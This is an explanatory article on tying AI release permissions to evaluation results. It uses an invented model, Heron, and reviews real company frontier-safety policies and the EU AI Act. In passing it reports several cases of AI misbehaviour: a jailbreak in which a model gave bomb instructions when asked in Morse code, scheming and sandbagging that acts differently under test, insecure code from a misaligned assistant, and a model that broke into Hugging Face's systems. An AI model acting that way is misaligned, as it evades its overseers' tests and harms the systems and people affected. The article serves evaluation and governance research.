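# Conditioning AI permissions on evaluation results when the evaluated and deployed systems may differ

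## What does it mean to make an AI system's permissions depend on evaluation results?

Some AI companies decide what they may do with a new system based on how it performed in a test, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of this practice into law. For example, a company might commit to releasing a model only after specialists have tried and failed to get useful help from it in making a biological weapon. Supporters call such rules "if-then" commitments: if a model has a certain ability, then the developer must have certain protections in place before proceeding. These rules protect people only to the extent that the test result also holds for the deployed system.

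### One model, from training to release

To illustrate the vocabulary, suppose a laboratory builds a language model called Heron. Heron is invented, but its stages follow the account of general-purpose AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

In pre-training, the first stage, the laboratory runs an enormous body of text through Heron for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Whenever Heron makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. These strengths are numbers called *weights*. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan for combining them, together define the model. Engineers save copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, as training goes on, so the laboratory ends up with a series of slightly different versions of Heron.

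In post-training, developers train the model on worked examples, reward good answers, and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. They typically alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so the model keeps changing over the course of testing.

Users never interact with a model's weights alone. The laboratory places a *system prompt*, a standing set of instructions, before every conversation. It also adds filters that block dangerous questions or answers, connects tools such as web search, and may send easy questions to a smaller and cheaper model. The *served system* is everything that produces the answer a user gets, including the serving software. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

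*Safeguards* are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. Heron's tendency to refuse is trained into its weights, the filter is separate software, and a limit on who may open an account is a rule outside both. An engineer can therefore change one safeguard without changing the others.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. One worry is that Heron might coach a novice through making a biological weapon. A primer published in September 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes the ideal experiment for testing this. Testers would give determined amateurs basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and count how many people in each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would produce weapons. Testers could instead have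 the amateurs work on a harmless organism that poses similar laboratory difficulties. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel, learn where advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into questions for an automated test. The most common method in 2024 was simpler. Testers asked the model questions about biology and chemistry, reasoning that a model that answered them badly would make a poor adviser. Each substitution makes the test cheaper but adds an assumption needed to connect the score to the original worry. Testers must also try to bring out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training, which specialists call *elicitation*.

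A *threshold* is the level at which the result changes what the developer may or must do. Policies usually describe it in words. The Carnegie Endowment's example involves a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, such as better than one in ten, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. No practical test measures that chance directly, so the developer uses a score on an easier test as a proxy and tends to set it cautiously. The first policy of the AI company Anthropic, for instance, required new tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that training could continue while the evaluations ran.

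Heron's laboratory does something cruder. It writes a hundred questions about troubleshooting laboratory work and fixes fifty correct answers as its threshold.

### Permissions and obligations

Different rules make different permissions depend on the evaluation result. The earliest is permission to continue training Heron. Another is permission for the laboratory's staff to use it internally, which outsiders seldom see. Later permissions cover limited release to chosen customers, general release through an app or API, and publication of the weights. Once the weights are published, anyone can run Heron on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests, and the laboratory cannot recall the copies.

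A single result can allow one of these steps and block another. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company could keep developing a model whose risk, after safeguards, it rated "high" or lower, but could release it only if the rating was "medium" or lower. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early statement of the idea by a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, also covers internal use. It says that a developer that could not stop a model from helping with biological weapons would have to keep the model from its own staff as well. The example in the Carnegie Endowment's primer is stricter, and rules out even storing such a model until its developer can protect it. The primer is more tentative about open weights, suggesting that some risks might justify tighter control of a company's private model without justifying the loss of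 what open models offer researchers and everyone else.

Obligations are things the developer must do. It may have to guard the weights against theft, strengthen its safeguards, report results to a public authority, or let outsiders run their own tests. Some of these measures are expensive. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes security levels, drawn from work at the research organisation RAND, that rise from ordinary commercial practice to defences against hacking groups and then against states. Painter, METR's policy director, recounts that a firm of about thirty people worried it might have to halt its research and put the entire team on security.

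Most company policies attach obligations to permissions. Under such a policy, the laboratory may release Heron if certain safeguards are in place. Some rules forbid a step until the system passes an evaluation (clearance rules), while others allow it until a result crosses a threshold (trigger rules).

### From scaling policies to if-then commitments

Painter dates METR's first formulation of the idea to early 2023, when METR was still the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center. METR asked developers which abilities they would be unprepared to handle safely if a model turned out to have them. Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a policy of this kind, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause the scaling of models, or delay their release, whenever the company's ability to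 build them outpaced its ability to make them safe. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. In a statement around the British government's AI safety summit that autumn, Anthropic explained the need for such a policy by describing a car industry in which each new model had some chance of gaining a dangerous new power, such as a rocket boost, that nobody had designed.

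In a statement published a week after Anthropic's policy, METR asked developers to name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe and the protections that current models need, test for early warning signs, be ready to pause, and let others check that they were keeping their commitments.

In the same season, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) urged companies to lay out "if-then" commitments as a stopgap until regulation was complete. It also called on governments to set legal requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. OpenAI published a framework of this kind in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had one by the middle of 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to write such policies and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could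 not keep its risks below their thresholds.

The practice already existed when the Carnegie Endowment's primer appeared that September. The primer stated the idea in a general form, independent of any one company's policy, that a regulator could also use: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and deployment or development must be delayed if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the primer, had helped METR develop the approach, so he was writing as an advocate, though he was candid about its weaknesses. A sequel, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposed six capabilities as thresholds, including helping a non-expert make a weapon of mass destruction and automating AI research. Karnofsky remarked there that companies had so far published their thresholds without explaining how they chose them.

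### Why people who disagreed could accept the same rule

In 2023, some researchers wanted a moratorium on AI development and others thought it far too early to worry. METR intended its proposal to appeal to both groups. This could work because the protections are required only if a model crosses the threshold. If testing costs *t*, the protections cost *m* (including the cost of delay), and the probability that a model crosses the threshold in the next few years is *p*, then the expected cost of the rule is roughly *t* + *p* × *m*. A sceptic who puts *p* near zero expects to pay for little beyond some tests. Someone who puts *p* near one expects to pay almost all of *m* as well, but considers that small compared with the harm. Both can accept the proposal while still disagreeing about *p*.

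They do have to agree that the protections are worth the burden once the ability exists, and that the tests will detect the ability. Much depends on the second point, which METR noted in a parenthesis, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

Painter says these policies also have a practical benefit, because managers hire people to build safeguards once they see that missing ones could delay the next model. He advises companies on them, so this is an insider's impression, but the mechanism is plausible.

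Not everyone agreed with this approach. *Taking control* (2023) called it self-defeating where the danger is human extinction, because it waits for the risk to materialise before anyone intervenes. It also objected that companies would judge themselves, face no penalty for breaking their commitments, and be allowed to break them if they feared a competitor. METR had suggested such an exception for developers whose rivals pressed ahead regardless, provided they openly admitted that their own scaling was no longer safe. It also said that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The Carnegie Endowment's primer concedes that people who think the risks are huge and imminent may never find the framework cautious enough, because no test can fully rule out an ability. It also notes doubts from the opposite side, among people who think nobody can usefully weigh an innovation's costs and benefits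 in advance.

Agreement was also easiest while the thresholds were far away and *m* could be left for later. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it had struggled to specify safeguards for models several generations off, and had deliberately left the higher safety levels undefined. It rewrote its policy that February. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports two of the company's reasons: a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful ones, and a rule that makes crossing a threshold very burdensome gives the developer a motive not to declare it crossed. The second reason is a problem for any rule of this type that lets the developer judge its own results.

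### The May test and the June system

Suppose, though, that the test is sound and the laboratory is honest. In May the laboratory gives its hundred questions to Heron's newest checkpoint, which answers 31 correctly. That is well below fifty, so the laboratory's rule allows Heron to go on general release.

Over the next few weeks, the engineers train Heron further to improve its performance on long scientific tasks. They also rewrite the system prompt and add a new filter to catch questions about dangerous pathogens. The system released to the public in June is still called Heron.

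Differences between the evaluated and deployed systems are not unusual. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 safety report, describe updates after release as a normal part of development and note that gains in ability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. METR's 2023 statement included better tools, prompting and fine-tuning in the "scaling" that a policy should govern. These differences may not be harmless. In *Managing extreme AI risks*, Bengio and colleagues warn that systems which lacked an ability in tests may well show it in slightly different settings or after further enhancement.

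Heron's three changes may have opposing effects. The extra training may have raised the score Heron would get if it were tested again, or made it refuse less often. The filter may keep users from using a capability that has increased. The new system prompt could help or hurt, and nobody can tell which just by reading it.

Anyone who relies on the May result in June is making an *identity claim*, namely that the deployed system matches the evaluated one in every respect that the evaluation's conclusion depends on. A new colour scheme for the app would not affect the claim, but a month of training on scientific work might. What can anyone conclude from Heron's 31 correct answers in May about the system that people are using in June?

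## What follows from a pass, and what from a fail?

On a test for a dangerous ability, wrong answers count in a model's favor. A system *passes* if its result allows the developer to go ahead, and *fails* if its result prevents that. Heron passed in May because it got 69 questions wrong. What the laboratory may conclude from that pass depends partly on the kind of rule it works under and partly on an argument that such rules seldom state.

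### Clearance rules and trigger rules

Under a *clearance rule*, a system is not permitted until it passes, and the developer carries the burden of proof. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes regulating the most capable AI models on the model of the American agencies that approve aircraft designs and drugs. A firm would need a regulator's authorisation before training a very large model, and could release it only after experiments had shown that it met an agreed list of requirements. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already discussed licences for deployment and development, reserving them for the highest-risk activities.

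Under a *trigger rule*, permission is the default, and anyone who wants to stop bears the burden of producing a result that crosses the threshold. If-then commitments have this form.

The default matters most when testing is poor. Suppose Heron's testers run out of time, or two tests disagree. A clearance rule makes the laboratory wait, which needlessly denies the public a useful product if Heron is harmless, while a trigger rule lets the laboratory proceed, which exposes the public to harm if Heron is dangerous. In 2023, critics of METR's proposal feared that governments would copy its trigger rule and leave auditors to prove danger, when other high-risk industries make the manufacturer prove safety. One defender had some sympathy with this concern but argued that a developer may be unable to gather evidence of safety without first building the larger model that a clearance rule forbids.

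Anthropic (2026) describes an inconclusive result. Its models came to know enough biology to do well on most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. The company applied its stricter safeguards anyway. Its written policy was a trigger rule, but in doubtful cases it acted as if it had a clearance rule and treated the lack of a clear pass as a fail.

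A clearance rule protects people when a result is missing or unclear, but not when a pass is false. *Certified Safe* recounts how, in 1937, an American drug company's control laboratory cleared a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody had tested whether it was toxic, and it contained a poison used as antifreeze. More than a hundred people died. A law that only required the company to run its own tests before selling the drug would not have prevented this, because the drug had passed the company's tests.

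The two kinds of rule also become hard to tell apart once testing is over. If Heron scores 31 under a trigger rule, the laboratory releases it, and everyone concerned treats the absence of an alarm as a clearance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro extends such a clearance to models that nobody has tested yet. If a model stays below the company's alert threshold, the company assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests are also below the dangerous level. Both kinds of rule therefore rest on the identity claim.

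### The argument behind a permission

The reasoning that leads from the May result to the June release has four premises:

1. The tested system passed the evaluation.
2. The pass supports a stated safety claim under stated conditions.
3. The deployed system is like the tested one wherever that claim depends on it.
4. People use the deployed system under conditions that the test covered.

If all four premises are true, the safety claim holds for the system people are using. For Heron, the claim might be that it cannot give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon through an ordinary chat window. Any one premise can be false while the others are true, and the consequences differ depending on which one is false.

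If the system did not really pass, there is no result to carry over, even if the laboratory deploys exactly what it tested. The cause may be a simple mistake, such as loading the wrong checkpoint or counting the wrong thing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, finds an unclear count in the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The company tested the model on 328 prompts and reported four on which it gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among them. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of answers that were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

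A genuine pass can support a weaker claim than the decision needs, as when the sulfanilamide mixture passed its flavour test. Barrett and colleagues found a subtler example when they reviewed a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers never intended, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. After about four person-months of work, the six reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model was poor at stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They did not express these judgements as numbers because the inputs would have been too subjective. Even so, the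 difference matters because a permission depends on the claim about deployment. For chemical and biological risks, Bengio and colleagues add that evaluations generally cover one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several AI systems. They consider it unclear whether the results understate or overstate the risk.

If the identity claim is false, the test result applies to a system that people are not using. This is the worry about Heron in June. But not every difference matters, and testers introduce some on purpose. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that an evaluator may test a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. If that version cannot help a weapon-maker, a release version that has the same knowledge but refuses more requests presumably cannot either. However, the result does not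 show how well the refusals work.

To check the identity claim at all, someone has to say what the tested system was. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's argument meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. (How large a change has to be before it breaks the premise is a difficult question in its own right.)

Finally, people may use the evaluated system under conditions the evaluation did not cover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks once it has stronger tools, different users or a new institutional setting. DeepMind's safety case covered "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not establish whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

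Kaur tried to measure how far test conditions are from ordinary use by comparing two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of shared wording, the test prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and only 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The comparison covers ordinary users, and Kaur concedes that it doesn't show how closely the prompts resemble real attacks. Whatever the measured distance, a clean result on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on the harm from another set unless someone adds an assumption that connects the two. That assumption also fails if a system acts differently when it recognises a test, because being tested is then itself one of the conditions that differ.

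### Why a fail usually settles more than a pass

Suppose Heron had answered 80 questions correctly in May. The laboratory would know that Heron had the ability, and could be fairly confident that the June system has it too. A new filter or system prompt limits users' access to the ability but does not remove it from the weights, and another month of training on scientific work is unlikely to make Heron worse at science. A fail on an ability test therefore often applies to other systems built on the same weights.

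A pass shows only that the test, with the elicitation used, did not bring out the ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are not enough to rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour. It mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code. People discovered this only after the system's release.

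We can quantify the asymmetry with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is if the system is dangerous with how probable it is if the system is safe. In Kaur's version, if a testing procedure produces a false alarm with probability ε, a success that testers can reproduce multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 1/ε. A false-alarm rate of 5% gives a factor of twenty. A clean result hardly changes the odds when the ability appears very rarely, because a capable model would probably have produced a clean result too. For example, a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has about a 59% chance (0.999^520) of giving none on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts.

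A fail may not show that the deployed system is dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment's primer warns that a model may appear to have a dangerous ability when it has only memorised similar tasks. A fail may also not carry over if it depended on a tool that the deployed system lacks. If a safeguard failed, the developer may be able to repair it.

A pass can be strong evidence against frequent misbehaviour. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a hundred has only about a 0.5% chance of a clean run through AdvBench. Kaur emphasises this, and calculates that at such a rate a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. The result is less striking than it sounds, because Kaur is comparing a harm rate of 1% with a rate of 0.5%. We would expect about five harmful answers at the first rate and about two and a half at the second. A single harmful answer is fewer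 than either, so it also counts in the model's favour. The more reliable finding is that prompt sets of this size can support claims about common misbehaviour but not about rare, catastrophic misbehaviour. Even that assumes the prompts are independent. Real sets contain many variations on the same request, which makes a clean run weaker evidence.

Using a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones helps more than adding prompts to a weaker test. Kaur estimates that if an expert attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed set of prompts. This assumes that a dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts and a safe one half as often. Testers can learn how often their own procedure succeeds only by trying it on a model that they know has the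 ability being tested for. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate.

### A worked example

With that rate in hand, anyone can calculate how much a pass is worth. The numbers below are invented and describe no real system.

Suppose that 10% of systems like the one under test are dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 are dangerous, and the test catches 80 of them and passes 20. The other 900 are safe, and the test fails 45 of them and passes 855. So 875 systems pass, of which 20 are dangerous:

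20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

The pass lowers the estimated risk from 10% to 2.3%. A fail would have raised it only to 80 / (80 + 45), or 64%, because some safe systems also fail.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the deployed system is a different one, to which the test result does not apply. If such replacements are as risky as an untested system, with a 10% chance of being dangerous, the overall figure is:

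0.70 × 2.3% + 0.30 × 10% ≈ 1.6% + 3.0% = 4.6%

That is about double the risk that the pass seemed to leave. Replacements may also be worse than the original, since developers usually change a system in order to make it more capable. If 30% of replacements are dangerous:

0.70 × 2.3% + 0.30 × 30% ≈ 1.6% + 9.0% = 10.6%

This is above the example's starting risk of 10% because the system may have been replaced with a dangerous one. The test still helped, since without it the same chance of a dangerous replacement would give a risk of 16%. But someone who remembers only that the system passed will believe the risk is 2.3% when it is more than four times that.

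| Which system people are using | No test | After a pass | After a pass on a perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly the tested one | 10% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 30% chance of a replacement, itself dangerous with probability 10% | 10% | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| 30% chance of a replacement, itself dangerous with probability 30% | 16% | 10.6% | 9.0% |

The last column assumes a test that never misses a dangerous system. Even then, the risk is 3% in one case and 9% in the other, because all of it comes from systems that nobody tested. Beyond some point, a developer gains more by making sure it deploys the system it tested than by improving the test.

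The same doubt weakens a fail much less than a pass. If there is a 30% chance that the deployed system is an ordinary replacement, the figure after a fail drops from 64% to about 48%, which would still stop most people from going ahead.

The example is harsh in treating the test result as irrelevant to the replacement. The June version of Heron descends from the May version and probably shares most of its weaknesses, so a pass in May is some evidence about June. For a small update, the true figure would be closer to 2.3%, though how much closer depends on the update.

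A small doubt about whether the deployed system is the one that was tested can do more damage when the test result is more impressive. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) construct a deliberately naive safety case for a coding assistant. They start with a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, in which case it writes insecure code on 1% of tasks. After it completes 1,000 tests without a fault, the probability that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. The paper uses this case to challenge the assumption that the assistant behaves in use as it did in testing, but the calculation is just as fragile if someone may have replaced the assistant. A 1% chance that the deployed assistant is a different one, with the original 50% chance of being misaligned, adds half a percentage point of risk, which is about a hundred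 times the risk that the tests appeared to leave.

### Making developers state their assumptions

Developers seldom write such premises down. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that any regulation that relies on evaluations should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that might help attackers.

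Barnett and Thiergart name three assumptions for tests of an existing model: that the testers have considered every relevant way the system could cause harm, that a system unable to do the easier proxy task cannot do the dangerous one either, and that the testers' elicitation has brought out what the system can do. They list seven more for predictions about future models. One is that the gap between the first warning signs and the dangerous ability, measured in training computation, will be large enough for testers to catch the signs in time. Safety buffers depend on this assumption, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can defend it robustly at present, because no method exists for predicting how large the gap will be or whether there will be one.

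Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about testing for misuse by people than about testing systems that act on their own. To assess misuse, testers have to do at least as well as a malicious user would. The developer can give them advantages, such as a version without safety training that they may also fine-tune, while the public has only monitored access. With an autonomous system, testers have no human user to match. They would have to come close to the limit of what the system can do, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently show that testers had done so.

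Under the proposal, development could not continue if the evaluations revealed too much danger or if the developer's justifications were missing or inadequate. The second condition makes this a clearance rule, because a developer who cannot defend its tests has to stop. For high-risk systems, the assumptions behind the evaluations would have to hold with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart believe that several of these assumptions cannot be justified today, so their rule would probably halt a good deal of work at once. People who doubt the danger will see it as effectively a moratorium. A regulator could instead adopt only the disclosure requirement, which would at least let outsiders know what a pass depended on.

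The list for existing models does not include the assumption that the deployed system is the same as the tested one. Barnett and Thiergart say that the list is incomplete, and this assumption would be a natural addition. Heron's laboratory would then have to name the checkpoint, safeguards and tools it tested in May, list what had changed by June, and explain why the changes did not affect the conclusion.

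### Risks that nobody notices

A list of assumptions can only cover dangers that someone has thought of. Critics made a similar objection to if-then commitments from the start, because a requirement to add protections if a model becomes dangerous takes effect only if somebody notices the danger. Heron's hundred questions are all about laboratory work, so if it is good at breaking into computer networks, no score on that test will reveal it.

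A clearance rule has the same weakness, because a regulator can demand evidence only about hazards it can identify. *Certified Safe* cites the difficulty of drawing up a comprehensive list of requirements as one of the main obstacles to its scheme.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, expected that stronger signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before anything catastrophic happened. He guessed that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, a figure one commenter called "wild". The expectation behind that figure is a forecast of the order in which abilities will appear, and Barnett and Thiergart say nobody can yet defend that kind of assumption.

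The Carnegie Endowment's primer gives a better reply, which does not require anyone to foresee the danger. Many threats call for the same protections, so a developer who guards its weights well against an expected risk also makes it harder for thieves to exploit abilities it did not expect. This argument is convincing for security but less so for narrower safeguards, since a filter that catches questions about pathogens will not stop a request for help with a cyberattack. It also depends on timing, because a trigger rule makes the shared protections compulsory only when a model crosses a threshold set for a foreseen danger. If an unforeseen danger comes first, the protections may not be in place unless the developer has to maintain them regardless of test results.

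## What do today's company policies and laws require, and of which system?

The rules for real models are seldom as simple as those of Heron's laboratory, which has one test, one number and one consequence. In late 2026 the developer of a leading model works under its own published policy, under European law if it sells there, and in the United States under a few state laws and a voluntary federal scheme. Almost none of these rules has a pass mark. They differ on who judges a result and on whether a bad one stops a release or only requires the developer to add safeguards. They also differ on what is evaluated, which may be a checkpoint, a model, a model with its safeguards, or a finished product.

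### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps the if-then form. It tracks three kinds of ability (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may release a model with High capability only once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In biology, a model counts as High if it gives someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021, and as Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. METR's comparison of company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), reproduces the framework's wording.

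OpenAI first applied the Critical label in September 2026, to its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The finding raised the standard that the safeguards had to meet but did not forbid release.

Permission under this policy therefore depends on two results, one about the model's ability and one about the strength of its safeguards. Weakening a filter around Astra would cast doubt only on the result about safeguards.

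Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is unusually explicit about what a pass means. If the company's assessment finds that a model has reached none of the framework's capability levels, the company deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment, because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm.

Google DeepMind may still proceed with a model that has reached one of the levels if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. For misuse, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and what is already available elsewhere. It reasons that its own release adds little risk if a rival's public model is about as capable and has few safeguards. The policy requires these misuse safeguards only for external deployment, so staff may use the model and researchers may train it further without them.

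When a model reaches one of the company's alert thresholds, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level above it and draws up a response. If the model is far from that level, the response may include changing the alert threshold. That is reasonable if the original threshold was too low, and Anthropic's trouble with quick biology tests suggests that some thresholds will be. But it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the company is correcting a threshold or weakening its policy.

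The policy makes "the appropriate governance function" responsible for the decision, and its section on governance is a single paragraph. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considered the new version an improvement overall but called that section thin. It also criticised the company for continuing to rely on its own judgement with little external accountability.

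### What Anthropic changed about pausing

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had the plainest rule of the three. The company could deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic could use interim measures if it was unable to put the full safeguards in place at once, but the rule kept the company's original commitment to pause when its safeguards lagged behind.

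Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) separated what the company promises from what it recommends. The policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July, lists Anthropic's own plans alongside more demanding measures for the whole industry. Those measures call for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is low at each threshold. Anthropic says it hopes to advance them but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

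Some firm promises remain. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the protections it already applies against helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. A duty to delay also survives, in an appendix, but it covers only "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. For such models, Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

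- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It then delays until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It then delays until its own risk reduction matches theirs.

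If a careless rival is close behind, neither applies. Yet that is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest.

Anthropic justifies the change by the risk that less careful developers would pull ahead and set the pace, while it lost its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not yet happened. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, and in the current text it states that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the appendix.

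If Anthropic believed it should not keep the old promise in a close race, withdrawing it in advance was more honest than breaking it later. The new policy also gives outsiders more information. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, share the unredacted text with at least 200 employees, and obtain outside review in certain cases.

A promise to pause matters most when the company would prefer to continue. A legislator who held back from regulating in 2024 because Anthropic had bound itself had no remedy when the company changed the terms. Under Anthropic's amendment procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose a change, and the Board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company's governing bodies has to agree, and Anthropic must publish the new version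 only by the day it takes effect, with no minimum notice.

Anthropic can change the thresholds and tests as well as the consequences. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold safety buffer in its first policy because it could not predict such margins with confidence. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic logged and explained these changes, and most of its explanations are reasonable, but its policy in one year is still weak evidence of what it will do the next.

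OpenAI has loosened its terms too. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework the company would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions. This differs less from its 2023 limit than it sounds, because the old ratings took safeguards into account and the new thresholds measure only ability. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one. This change is more serious because it lets the least careful competitor influence what OpenAI may do.

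A company can also tighten its rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company had found that Astra might be Critical, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. This clearance rule would apply before there was a finished model to release. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, and the company had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. So a firm may well stop when it sees a reason to, but its policy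 can't assure outsiders that it will stop when it doesn't want to.

California gives such policies some legal force. Senate Bill 53, as quoted in METR's comparison, requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes its thresholds for catastrophic risk and to comply with it, but the developer still chooses the thresholds. Companies can also address the law in a different document from their best-known policy. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, and Anthropic also addresses the Californian law separately. Readers therefore have to compare the documents to learn which promises the state can enforce.

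### The European Union

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include attempts to make the model misbehave, but the Act sets no score that the model must achieve. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) points out that the Act also offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain. Developers therefore have to define it themselves while specialists still dispute the methods.

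The Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, fills part of this gap. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. But each developer sets these tiers itself, much as it does under its own policy.

The difference is that a public authority can intervene. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes powers to supervise models after they reach the market and to impose fines. The developer does not have to get the AI Office's permission before release or use an independent evaluator. If Heron's laboratory released the June version based on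 the May test, the Office could act only once people were already using the system.

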